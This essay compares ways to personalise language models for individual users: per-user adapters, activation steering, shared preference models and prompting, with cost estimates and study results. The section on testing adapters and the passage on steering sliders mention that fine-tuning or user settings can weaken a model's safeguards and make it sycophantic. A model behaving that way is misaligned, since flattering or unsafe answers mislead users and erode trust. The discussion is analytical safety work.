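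Keeping up with people's changing views requires more frequent training. Monthly retraining on the 8-billion-parameter model would cost $89 million a year at the optimistic rate of 8 seconds per user. A hypernetwork is cheaper to update. At the published rate of 0.57 seconds per adapter, producing one new adapter for every user would cost about $520,000 on rented H100s, plus the cost of retraining the hypernetwork when the base model changes.

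Retraining also requires keeping users' messages. At 400 KB per person, they take less space than the adapters, but a company that promised to discard them after training couldn't move its users to a new model. If people kept their histories on their own devices, as some advocates of personal adapters want, the company would have to ask each of them to take part in the retraining.

An operator can delete a user's data more easily with separate adapters than with a shared model. If the daughter closes her account, the operator deletes her adapter file and her messages. If she wants to remove only what she wrote about her father's illness, the operator can delete those messages and train a new adapter for less than a cent. Even if 1 per cent of users asked for this every month, the computing would cost about $74,000 a month.

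Sharing parameters across users makes it harder to delete one person's data. In the PER-PCS method, for example, one person's adapter supplies pieces for many other people's adapters. If that person withdraws, the operator has to rebuild all of those adapters or argue that the pieces no longer contain anything personal. A hypernetwork has the same problem, since nobody can remove one person's contribution from its weights.

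### Testing a billion variants

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when every training example is harmless. Training on someone's friendly, obliging messages may make the model more obliging in general, including with dangerous requests. An operator can't assume that an adapter is safe because the base model was, and every round of retraining would produce another 1.2 billion adapters to check.

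Suppose the operator tests each adapter on 1,000 prompts, with each prompt and its reply totaling 400 tokens. Producing the replies takes 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, twice as many as training. If another model of the same size then reads and grades them, testing costs four times as much as training, or about $30 million per round. The actual cost would be higher, because generating text uses a chip less efficiently than training does.

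The results would still be hard to use. If the automatic grader flagged one adapter in a thousand and a person spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 100,000 hours. That is more than 50 years of full-time work, and the next round of tests wouldHave to be reviewed too. The tests would also miss rare failures. An adapter that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 prompts.

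Testing a random sample is much cheaper, but at this scale it could miss many failures. If 10,000 randomly chosen adapters all passed, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 would fail the same test. Among 1.2 billion users, that could still mean 360,000 failing adapters, and the operator would not know whose they were. A filter on every adapter's replies would catch some obvious dangers, but it would help less against an adapter that has learned to agree with everything a user writes, since each reply might look harmless on its own.

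Regional models don't have this problem. At the small size, one adapter for each of 200 countries would take up a total of 1.4 GB and fit on a single chip. Millions of people would share each adapter, so native speakers could test it for weeks before release.

Computing costs are not the main obstacle to giving every user a small adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. At three replies a day per user, storage, monthly retraining and the slowdown measured on standard vLLM would cost about $143 million a year, or 12 cents per user. A model the size of the largest Llama would cost about fifty times as much, or $6 per user per year. A subscription could cover that, though a free service might not. For large adapters, chip memory is the first limit, and full copies of the model are too expensive at any stage.

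With small adapters, the limiting cost is checking how each variant behaves, because better software makes computing time cheaper but doesn't do the same for human review. An operator can reduce this cost by building all the adapters from the same few patterns and testing combinations from across their range. But someone whose values lie outside that range would still need an adapter that is trained and tested separately.

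## The case for steering activations instead of retraining

With activation steering, a company can keep one frozen model for all its users and still give them different answers. Each user's setting is only a steering vector and its strength, which the company can change, reverse or remove between messages. If the stroke patient's daughter feels the model keeps pushing her towards her father's house, she can switch the setting off at once. She could also unload an adapter, but correcting one takes more training.

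Steering also takes little compute to serve. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in the cost estimate, it takes 4,096 additions per token, while the small adapter takes about 6.8 million operations. A server can stack the vectors for all the users in a batch and add them in one step, which avoids the many small matrix products that slow down personal adapters.

Steering might also reduce the work of checking how each variant behaves, which is the main obstacle to personal adapters. An operator could prepare one vector for each of a few values, such as family duty versus independence, and vary only the strength of each vector from user to user. The operator would then have to test a handful of vectors instead of a billion adapters. For this to work, each vector must have its intended effect on every kind of request without changing the effects of the others.

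### Finding a vector and setting its strength

To find a vector, a developer needs two sets of text that differ in one trait and in as little else as possible. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did this for 36 traits of writing style, such as a formal tone or the use of similes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to show each trait, instructions to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model threw out answers that didn't follow them. At each layer, the vector is then

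v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait),

where the means cover all the tokens in the remaining answers. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with averages of (0.9, 0.2, 1.5) for formal answers and (0.1, 0.2, 1.4) for the others. The vector would be (0.8, 0, 0.1). Anything the two sets share, such as the subject of coffee, largely cancels out.

Developers choose the layer and the strength mostly by trial and error. Subbiah and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, and had a model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they chose the one that showed the trait most, then tested nearby strengths in steps of 0.1. Strengths are hard to compare across studies because the vectors differ in length.

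The limit on coherence is necessary because too much strength damages the text. An activation also carries the topic and the grammar of the half-written sentence, and a large enough vector drowns these out. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they met in training, and the model starts to repeat itself or lose the thread. Du and colleagues express this mathematically. If F is the part of the model after the steered layer, a small change δ alters the scores of the possible next tokens by

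F(h + δ) − F(h) = Jδ + an error of order ‖δ‖²,

where J is the matrix of F's slopes at h. Doubling the strength doubles the first term, which is the predictable effect, but it can quadruple the error.

### Learning from a user's corrections

A user's corrections can reveal preferences that she would never think to write down. The daughter might ask "what about my brother?" every time the model leaves him out. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn such corrections into a vector. They take the model's activations for the first reply in a conversation and for a reply after the user's feedback, and average the difference over the user's S conversations:

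v_u = (1/S) Σ (h_after − h_first).

The method assumes that averaging across conversations mostly cancels out the changes specific to any one of them and preserves what the user asks for repeatedly. If the specific changes are independent, averaging 60 conversations shrinks them by a factor of √60, or nearly eight.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each person in 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. The steered and unsteered models then replied on ten new topics per user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the user's profile but didn't know which replies were steered, picked the better reply in each pair. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

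The best setting used the last reply in each conversation, averaged over all its tokens, with a strength of 0.05. It raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 on the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 on the larger one. A 241-point lead means winning about 80 per cent of comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

Reversing the vector's sign lowered ratings on the smaller model by about 240 points, so its direction clearly mattered. Using other users' vectors instead of the user's own lowered them by only 32 to 72 points. If those points are comparable with the overall gain, less than a third of the gain was personal, and the rest came from changes that many users want. This check covered just five users.

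No people took part as users or judges. The LinkedIn profiles gave biographical and professional facts but no preferences about replies, so the model that played a nurse had to infer what a nurse would want, and the judge had to infer it from the same profile. The steered replies may only have come closer to the preferences that language models associate with nurses.

Wang and colleagues also used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user reveals a preference, talks at length about unrelated things, and then asks a question to which the preference applies. Steering Qwen3-8B at a strength of 0.05 raised the share of replies that respected the preference from 68.8 to 76.4 per cent. At a strength of 0.07, the share was 76.1 per cent. This shows that a vector can help a model respect a preference the user expressed much earlier in the conversation, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a developer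 can infer a preference from months of corrections.

A single average also can't represent preferences that depend on the situation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the daughter wants blunt answers about her job and gentle ones about her father, her corrections may cancel out.

### Choosing vectors to fit the request

FleetPilot, a system by Du and colleagues, deals with this by storing vectors for each past interaction and using only those that fit the new request. To make them, it runs the model twice on the same past question and recorded reply, once with related items from the user's own history in the prompt and once with items from other people's histories. Only the added history changes between runs, so any difference in the activations should come from it.

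Each interaction yields two vectors because each layer of the model has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the result at each position. When a request arrives, a search program finds the past interactions closest to it in meaning, and FleetPilot averages their vectors into s_attn and s_mlp. At the chosen layer, it then computes

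u′ = u + α s_attn

m′ = g(u′) + β s_mlp

output = u′ + m′,

where u is the activation after attention, g is the MLP, and α and β are the two strengths. The MLP therefore works on an activation that the first vector has already changed.

Du and colleagues compared FleetPilot with OPPU, which trains an adapter for each user, and PER-PCS, which assembles one from other users' adapters. They sampled 200 users for each dataset.

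| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Research abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Choosing web functions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 17.8 | 38.5 | 83.9 |
| PER-PCS | 17.6 | 36.0 | 84.0 |
| FleetPilot | 18.2 | 39.9 | 85.7 |

FleetPilot scored highest on all three tasks, though by less than half a point on headlines. All three methods had examples from the user's history in the prompt. On web functions, such examples had raised accuracy from 60 to about 84 per cent without steering or an adapter. The comparison shows that steering can slightly improve results when added to retrieved text, but not that it can replace that text.

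Steering increased the time for 200 requests by 6 per cent for abstracts, 15 per cent for headlines and 16 per cent for web functions, mostly because of the search for suitable vectors. A user's vectors took up less than 1 MB, against 18 MB for an adapter. Preparing them involves no training, but running the model twice on each interaction takes about as much computation as one training pass for an adapter, and the added history increases that further. FleetPilot saves computation later, because a new interaction needs only its own two runs.

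The method also works with short histories. On abstracts, it led OPPU by 1.6 points with about six past items per user and by 1.4 points with 59, so its advantage hardly depended on the amount of data.

Du and colleagues present handling fast-changing preferences as another strength of FleetPilot. On headlines from three time periods, it led OPPU by 0.4, 0.4 and 2.2 points. But their examples of change are differences in subject and tone, such as a personal essay about children and a report on a documentary film, and none involves a person changing an opinion. FleetPilot also searches for similar interactions, not recent ones, so it could keep following the views that the daughter held before her father's stroke, just as an old adapter would.

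### Other contrasts

Personal steering methods differ largely in what they compare. StyleVector takes the activations for a user's own past texts and subtracts those for neutral texts that the model writes for the same tasks. In tests by Du and colleagues, it did slightly worse than the adapter method OPPU on headlines and abstracts and slightly better on web functions, so steering doesn't consistently beat adapters.

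Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, object that much of what people write is boilerplate, which dilutes the vector. They measure how far the user's other texts help the model predict each token t:

Δ = log p(t | the user's other texts) − log p(t | no other texts).

Δ is 1.6 if the other texts raise a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, but 0.03 if they raise it from 0.30 to 0.31. SteerX keeps the high-scoring tokens, turns them into a coherent description of the user, and uses that description instead of the full history. Zhao and colleagues report that this improved two existing steering methods, including StyleVector. But SteerX may work better for habits of style than for values. A view that the daughter rarely expressed gets little support from her other texts, so SteerX could discard it along with the boilerplate.

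*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to a phone assistant that offers help without being asked. The method contrasts a suggestion that the user rejected or ignored with the user's own description of what the assistant should have done. It keeps separate vectors for five kinds of preference, including when to interrupt and how much to do without asking. Repeated complaints strengthen a vector up to a fixed limit, and the strength fades when no recent feedback supports it. This fading, which FleetPilot lacks, would help someone whose views have changed. In simulations, steering performed nearly as well as DPO, which trains the weights on preferred and rejected answers, although the DPO-trained assistant timed its interruptions better during familiar activities. In a separate study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised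 assistant's replies.

### Letting users set the strength

A company doesn't have to infer a user's preferences if the user can set them. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built vectors for preferences such as budget versus luxury. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of answer, and used its coefficients as the vector. All users share the same vectors, and only the strength applied differs from user to user.

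The researchers tried three ways of setting the strength. In the first, users move a slider during the conversation. In the second, they choose between sample answers beforehand until the system settles on a value. In the third, the system adjusts the strength in the background according to how positively the user responds. Fourteen people used these chatbots for everyday planning, and the results suggest that steering can match people's preferences better than prompting alone. The participants disagreed about how much control they wanted and whether a setting should persist. With so few participants, the study mainly suggests that the idea is worth pursuing.

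Bo and colleagues give an example of why a persistent setting might help. A woman on a low income asks for a restaurant where she can treat herself, and the model suggests one with a Michelin star. A budget vector would keep the suggestions within her means, while her request would move them to the upper end of that range. A family-duty setting could similarly shape the advice when the daughter asks about a job abroad without mentioning her father. She might welcome its influence, or she might forget the setting and mistake the advice for the model's neutral view. The influence would be harder to notice there than in restaurant suggestions, where users can see the prices.

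### Steering towards a country's values

Dang and colleagues tested whether steering could move the values of small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, towards those of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. They wrote 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law with the help of a language model, and used half to find the vectors and half to test them. One vector runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Neither vector is specific to a country, so the researchers set the steering strength for each country to bring the model as close as possible to its position on the map.

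The three models responded differently. Llama moved little, even when the researchers combined the vector with a long profile of the country in the prompt. Adding the profile mostly moved Gemma further in the vector's direction, while in Qwen it also changed the direction. On average, the combination brought all three models closer to the countries' positions than the vector or the profile did alone. Increasing the steering strength beyond 0.5 to 0.6 moved the models no further.

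Each vector also moved the dimension that it was supposed to leave alone. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it by

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|.

A ratio of 0 means full independence, and a ratio of 1 means that both dimensions move equally far.

| Model | Vector alone | Vector and country profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
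| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The traditional end of the first dimension includes the importance of God and respect for authority. The survival end of the second includes distrust of other people and the belief that homosexuality is never justifiable. A devout user who wants a model to take her faith seriously could therefore also get one that is less accepting of gay people, whatever her own view of them.

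Dang and colleagues point out that the two dimensions are correlated among people too, at 0.474 across countries, so a model that had learned only the facts about human societies would show some of the same coupling. But with a correlation of that size, a country's position on one dimension accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation on the other. Many countries and individuals combine the two in other ways, and a personal setting ought to serve those individuals.

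A developer could try to cancel the side effect with the second vector. Suppose each vector moves its own dimension by 1 and the other by e. To move only the first dimension by 1, the strengths a and b have to satisfy

a + eb = 1 and ea + b = 0,

so a = 1/(1 − e²) and b = −e/(1 − e²). With Gemma's ratio of 0.77, a is about 2.5 and b about −1.9. Moving one dimension by itself takes two and a half times the strength, plus a strong push against the other dimension. But the models stop responding above 0.6, so if the first vector can't go beyond its usual limit, Gemma can move only about 40 per cent as far. The calculation assumes that the effects are linear and the same in both directions, which is a simplification.

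The subject of the dilemma also matters. Gemma's ratio was 0.56 for family dilemmas and 0.88 for work dilemmas. In Qwen, the same vector shifted the answers on work and on law in opposite directions. The daughter's question is about both her family and her job, so an operator could hardly predict what a "traditional" setting would do to the reply. Filial duty wasn't among the ten values the vectors covered. The test also compared only the probabilities of two options and didn't check what advice the steered models would write.

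Steering also made the models somewhat worse at general knowledge. On 1,000 test questions, the vectors alone lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma. With both the vectors and a country profile, Gemma lost up to 7.8 points. A daughter who gets advice closer to her values might also get more wrong answers about her father's care benefits.

### New tasks and several traits at once

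A user's values should shape an email as well as an answer to a direct question. Subbiah and colleagues tested whether steering vectors carry over between such tasks, using Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Even on short questions like those used to find the vectors, some traits were much easier to steer than others. Steering worked well in both models for bullet points and a formal or informal tone, but badly for rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions. The successful traits mostly affect the whole text and resemble what the models often write anyway. Steering for some traits worked in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen.

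When the researchers applied the same vectors to summaries and emails, many lost much of their effect. The vectors for addressing the reader as "you" and for dividing a text under headings transferred poorly in both models, but the vector for tweet style had a stronger effect than before. Different judge models scored the two kinds of task, which may explain part of the change. Still, a vector that an operator has tested on short questions can behave differently when the model writes a letter to an employer.

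It is unclear whether values would carry over better than style. A value can affect a whole reply, as a formal tone does, or only one sentence, such as the one about whether the daughter should go home. Conditional expressions, which appear only occasionally, were among the hardest traits to steer.

Users also have more than one preference. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors using four methods, including averaging them and adding each at a different layer. With every method, the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew. Part of the reason is geometric. Averaging four vectors leaves each at a quarter of its original strength. If a developer instead adds four perpendicular vectors of equal length at full strength, their sum is twice as long as each one, which brings the text closer to incoherence.

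Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) describe the merged vectors in *SYNC* as noise for one another. Putting them at separate layers reduces the interference, but the developer then has to search for a good layer for each vector. FleetPilot avoids part of the problem by using only vectors that fit the request. Bo and colleagues steered one preference at a time in their main experiments to keep the model stable.

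Interference also makes steering harder to check. Suppose an operator offers ten value sliders with five positions each. If the sliders were independent, the operator could test just 50 settings. Because they affect one another, it would have to consider about 9.8 million combinations or limit users to a few sliders at a time. Users may also prefer flattering, overconfident or unsafe answers, and choose settings that could weaken the model's safeguards.

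Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so people who use a closed model such as ChatGPT can't add vectors themselves and depend on the provider to offer the controls. Like an adapter, a vector fits only the model version it came from, so UPSHIFT would have to process a user's old conversations again after each update. Shared sliders are easier to maintain because the provider finds one new set of vectors for everyone and adjusts the scale, so the daughter's slider can stay where she left it.

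## Whether prompts and shared preference models already do the job

The simplest way for the stroke patient's daughter to get advice that fits her values is to write them down. Her profile might say, "I would give up a holiday for my father, but not a promotion. Always ask what my brother could do." A capable model can follow these two sentences from the first message, without a training run or a steering vector. She can edit the profile when she changes her mind and paste it into another company's chatbot.

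People who think prompting is enough argue that a language model has already learned what it means to put family first from the many accounts in its training data. The only missing information is that a particular user does so, and a sentence in the prompt can supply it. If they are right, a company that trains an adapter for that user is paying for something a prompt could do.

### Profiles and retrieved history

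Chat assistants already use prompts to personalize their answers. ChatGPT, for example, lets users write standing instructions and can save details from their conversations. This memory is mostly text that the software stores and adds to the prompt when the user returns, while the model itself stays the same for everyone.

A profile condenses the software's information about a user into a few sentences. With retrieval, the software keeps the full record and searches it for items similar to each new request. To tag a film, for example, it finds similar films the user has already tagged and lists their descriptions and tags above the new film's description. The model then follows the pattern in those examples to tag the new film.

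*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tested retrieval and per-user adapters on the seven tasks of LaMP, the benchmark that OPPU also used. Compared with a model without personal information, retrieval improved results by an average of 14.92 per cent and adapters by 1.07 per cent. Using both improved them by 15.98 per cent, only about one point more than retrieval alone.

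Salemi and Zamani tested adapters under difficult conditions. To protect privacy, they trained each adapter only on its owner's data, whereas OPPU's developers first taught the model the task with other people's examples and then picked the users with the longest histories. Adapters also did better for users with more data. Their largest gain was on email subject lines, the only task built on a private dataset. The other tasks use public texts that the model may have seen during its original training, in which case an adapter would have less to add.

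### A few weights for each user

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. The daughter may struggle to explain her view of duty but know at once which of two replies she would rather read. A shared preference model learns from such choices. It contains a few scoring functions that are the same for all users, φ₁ to φ_K, and gives each user u a short list of weights, w_u. Her score for reply y to request x is

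r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y).

The probability that user u prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_u(A) − r_u(B)), the same rule AceGPT's reward model used for a whole population.

Suppose one component rewards family duty and the other rewards independence. Reply A advises her to move home, and reply B advises her to keep her job and pay for care.

| | Family duty | Independence | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
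|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Reply B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Someone with the first set of weights would have a 77 per cent chance of choosing A, and someone with the second set would have a 31 per cent chance.

For a new user, the scoring functions are already fixed, and only the weights are unknown. If the two weights must add up to 1, the only number to estimate is w, the weight on family duty. The difference between the two replies' scores is 4w − 2. If she picks the family-first reply in three out of four similar comparisons, the best estimate solves σ(4w − 2) = 0.75, which gives w = 0.77. The standard error is 0.29, so she could easily weigh the two values equally. Choosing the family-first reply in 12 out of 16 comparisons would give the same estimate with half the error. A handful of choices is enough for a rough estimate, far fewer than training an adapter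 requires.

### How PReF and LoRe learn the weights

Two methods from 2025 learn the components from many people's choices, much as a film service learns tastes from ratings. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, PReF. It arranges the choices in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies, then looks for the few components and weights that best reproduce the grid. This works only if several people have judged the same pairs, which is rare in real datasets, so the study used language models to simulate many of the users.

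PReF also chooses its questions. Let d be the difference between two replies' component scores and p the predicted probability that the user picks the first. The information from her earlier answers is

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI,

where β controls a penalty that keeps her weights from becoming extreme. PReF builds the next pair of replies so that d points where H contains the least information. If the daughter had already answered several questions that set duty against independence, the next might test whether she likes blunt advice. With 15 such questions, PReF predicted preferences as well as it did with more than 40 random ones.

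In the human test, 28 volunteers each chose between two replies to 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to learn how much weight each volunteer gave to its shared preference components. In the other 15, volunteers preferred its personalised reply to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is a respectable gain for a few minutes' effort. But the components probably captured style, because Shenfeld and colleagues had derived them from simulated users with assigned tastes such as short or long answers. GPT-4 labelled the components based on their highest- and lowest-scoring replies, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

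*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an already trained reward model that turns each reply into 4,096 numbers. It trains only a matrix, which reduces these numbers to a few component scores, and each user's weights on those scores. Unlike PReF's weights, LoRe's can't be negative and must add up to 1. A user who dislikes what one component rewards therefore needs another component that rewards the opposite.

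Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) independently reran LoRe while testing their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two replies a new user preferred. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| New users | Original test: one model for everyone | Original test: LoRe | Re-run: one model for everyone | Re-run: LoRe | Re-run: VRF |
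|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Annotators of Reddit summaries | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM participants | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

In the original test, LoRe had nine comparisons for each of 1,000 new simulated users, 50 for each of 20 annotators, and about four for each of 643 people from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from participants in 75 countries. The simulated users are a weak test because the researchers built their preferences as weighted sums of ten reward models' scores, which is exactly the structure LoRe is designed to find.

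The PRISM result matters most because it involves many real people and very little data from each. LoRe's ten-point lead over a single model for everyone disappeared when Lee and colleagues re-ran the test. Their test was not identical, since they trained a whole model of 0.6 billion parameters instead of a thin layer on top of a finished reward model. They also had their own method, VRF, to promote, but it gained only 1.4 points on PRISM. The original ten-point lead is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect from four comparisons per person.

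VRF tries to deal with scarce data by keeping track of how uncertain it is about each user. It turns every comparison i into an estimate μᵢ with a variance σᵢ², and combines them as

μ_u = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), with variance 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

A clear choice therefore counts for more than an ambiguous one, and the variance falls as choices accumulate. Contradictory choices reduce it as fast as consistent ones, unless the network that produces the estimates marks them as uncertain. If a daughter chose her father one week and her career the next, the result could be a confident estimate that her preference lies somewhere between the two.

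The weights take up almost no storage. On PRISM, PReF improved little with more than six components, and six weights take 12 bytes per user, or 14 GB for 1.2 billion users. But the weights can only express preferences that the components measure. If no component measures whether a reply mentions siblings, the weights can't express the daughter's wish to hear about her brother, however many comparisons she makes.

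### From a score to a reply

A preference model only scores replies, so a language model has to write them. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the language model writes N replies and the user sees the one the preference model scores highest. With 16 candidates of 300 tokens each, the language model writes 4,800 tokens to deliver 300. Putting a 500-token user profile in the prompt takes much less compute, because the model only has to read it.

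Best-of-N also can't select a reply the model never wrote. If one reply in 20 expresses the user's view, 16 attempts have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 15 per cent. The method therefore works worst for people whose views the model rarely expresses, and training that makes a model's answers less varied adds to the problem.

PReF's test on PRISM applied the score while the model was writing, instead of after it had finished a reply. Bose and colleagues suggest training one language model for each component and blending them according to the user's weights. This would avoid a separate model for each user, but the operator would have to train and run all of these component models. Their experiments measured only how well LoRe predicts choices, so they don't show whether users would like the blended replies.

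### Direct comparisons

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same task, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the task was to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's name. The other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept.

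A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. This penalises steering that inserts the concept but makes the answer less relevant or fluent.

The table lists these results alongside other direct comparisons. "Adapter" means LoRA in AxBench and OPPU in Du and colleagues' study. "Steering" means each study's best steering method, and "scoring" means using a personalised model or judge to guide or select the reply.

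| Study | Test | Prompt | Adapter | Steering | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salemi and Zamani | Seven LaMP tasks, gain in % | 14.9 | 1.1 | | |
| Wu and colleagues | Concepts, 2 billion parameters, score from 0 to 2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | |
| Wu and colleagues | Concepts, 9 billion parameters, score from 0 to 2 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.52 | |
| Du and colleagues | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 16.7 |
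| Du and colleagues | Research abstracts, ROUGE-1 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 39.1 |
| Du and colleagues | Choosing web functions, % correct | 84.2 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | PRISM, 7 billion parameters, % of wins over an unpersonalised reply | 61.9 | | | 80.2 |

Prompting is clearly better only in the first three rows. The rows from Du and colleagues measure only what each method adds to a prompt that already contains past examples, and no method added more than 2.2 points. An adapter added about one point on headlines and abstracts and nothing on choosing web functions.

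AxBench gave prompting an advantage that it lacks with real users. The prompt named the concept, while a steering vector had to be found from examples. A user's taste in headlines has no name, so the prompt can only show past headlines for the model to infer the pattern. That probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. AxBench is therefore the better guide when a user can state what she wants.

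The steering scores in AxBench come from a new method that trains the vector to produce the desired text. The ordinary method, a difference of averages, scored only 0.24 at both model sizes. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features to steer with, scored even lower. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was partly unfair. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, so prompting still ranks first.

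The only comparison with prompts that users wrote themselves uses PRISM, whose participants had described how they wanted a model to behave. Replies based on these descriptions beat unpersonalised ones in 61.9 per cent of cases, while PReF's replies did so in 76.7 per cent after five choices and 80.2 per cent after ten. However, language models stood in for the participants, both making the choices PReF learned from and judging the replies. PReF could therefore learn the simulated participants' habits directly, whereas the prompts described what the real participants wanted.

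None of these comparisons tests whether a method gets a user's values right. PRISM comes closest, because some of its conversations were about values or controversial subjects, but the win rates combine those conversations with the rest. The other tests concern writing, classification, product ratings, concepts and web functions. Dang and colleagues compared a prompt with steering on values, but for countries, not individuals.

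### Long histories and forgotten preferences

Du and colleagues varied the number of past examples in a prompt and found that it did not work better the more of a user's history it contained.

| Examples in the prompt | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Research abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Web functions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 35.0 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 36.5 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 37.0 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 37.7 | 83.3 |
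| 10 | 16.3 | 37.7 | 79.7 |

Three examples were enough for web functions, and ten lowered accuracy by more than four points. The additional examples are less relevant to the request and may suggest a different response. Summarising the history avoids this problem, but a summary tends to omit rare and recent views. If the daughter wrote about her career for ten years and about her father for one week, a summary of her messages could easily leave him out.

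Dating the statements would help, because software could then put newer ones first or ask her which of two conflicting ones still holds. She can check a written profile and see that it is out of date, which she can't do with an average of her old choices.

Models also lose track of preferences during a conversation. When Wang and colleagues ran PrefEval without steering, Qwen3-8B chose the option that fitted the user's earlier preference in 78.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but its written replies respected the preference only 68.8 per cent of the time. It evidently recognised some preferences that it then failed to apply. GPT-5.4 was similarly better at predicting the answers of a country's people than at using those answers when a user only said where she was from.

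Steering raised the multiple-choice figure to 83.6 per cent and also improved the written replies. It would be simpler for the software to repeat the preference just before the new question. That may well close much of the gap, because the model would no longer have to find one sentence in a long conversation.

Prompts have more trouble with preferences that users can't state, because a user can't write in her profile what she has never noticed about herself. But the software can put her past choices or corrections into the prompt and have the model infer what they have in common. It could also turn her answers to PReF's questions into a sentence such as "You usually prefer advice that keeps your job", which she could accept or reject. This last step seems worth the trouble for values, because a wrong guess about her duty to her father could do more harm than one about her taste in headlines,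 by affecting a decision she can't easily reverse.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

AxBench offers some evidence that prompting is enough. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the scores for LoRA and the best steering method fell slightly. A larger model follows instructions better, which helps every prompt, whereas an adapter or steering vector has to be remade for each new model. Both models are small and old by now, so the gap between prompting and the other methods may have widened.

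However, UPSHIFT improved the ratings of replies about as much on a 32-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion-parameter one. Its simulated users never stated their preferences in a profile, so the larger model had none to follow more closely. Stronger models should get better at following a long profile and noticing when two statements in it conflict, and they may also infer more from a few corrections. But if a new user has sent four messages and none bears on whether she would give up a promotion for her father, no model can tell from them, so she would have to say or be asked.

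### Who can use which method

The choice of method also depends on who runs the model.

| | Prompt | Choosing among several replies | Adapter | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a closed chatbot | Yes | By hand | No | No |
| Developer using a closed model | Yes | Yes | If the provider offers fine-tuning | Usually not |
| Anyone running an open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More developers can use shared preference models than adapters or steering, because best-of-N needs only finished replies for the preference model to choose from. Shenfeld and colleagues personalised GPT-4o's output this way without seeing its weights or activations. A developer could do the same with a current closed model, but would have to pay for every candidate reply.

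The daughter could avoid these restrictions by running an open model on her own computer. She could train an adapter or add steering vectors, and no company would see the messages about her father, whereas the provider of a closed model receives her profile or the retrieved messages with every request. But the model she can run at home will usually be weaker. In AxBench, the 9-billion-parameter model with a prompt scored 1.07, while no method got the smaller model above 0.73. If she can describe what she wants, a better model with a good prompt is likely to serve her better than a weaker one she can steer.

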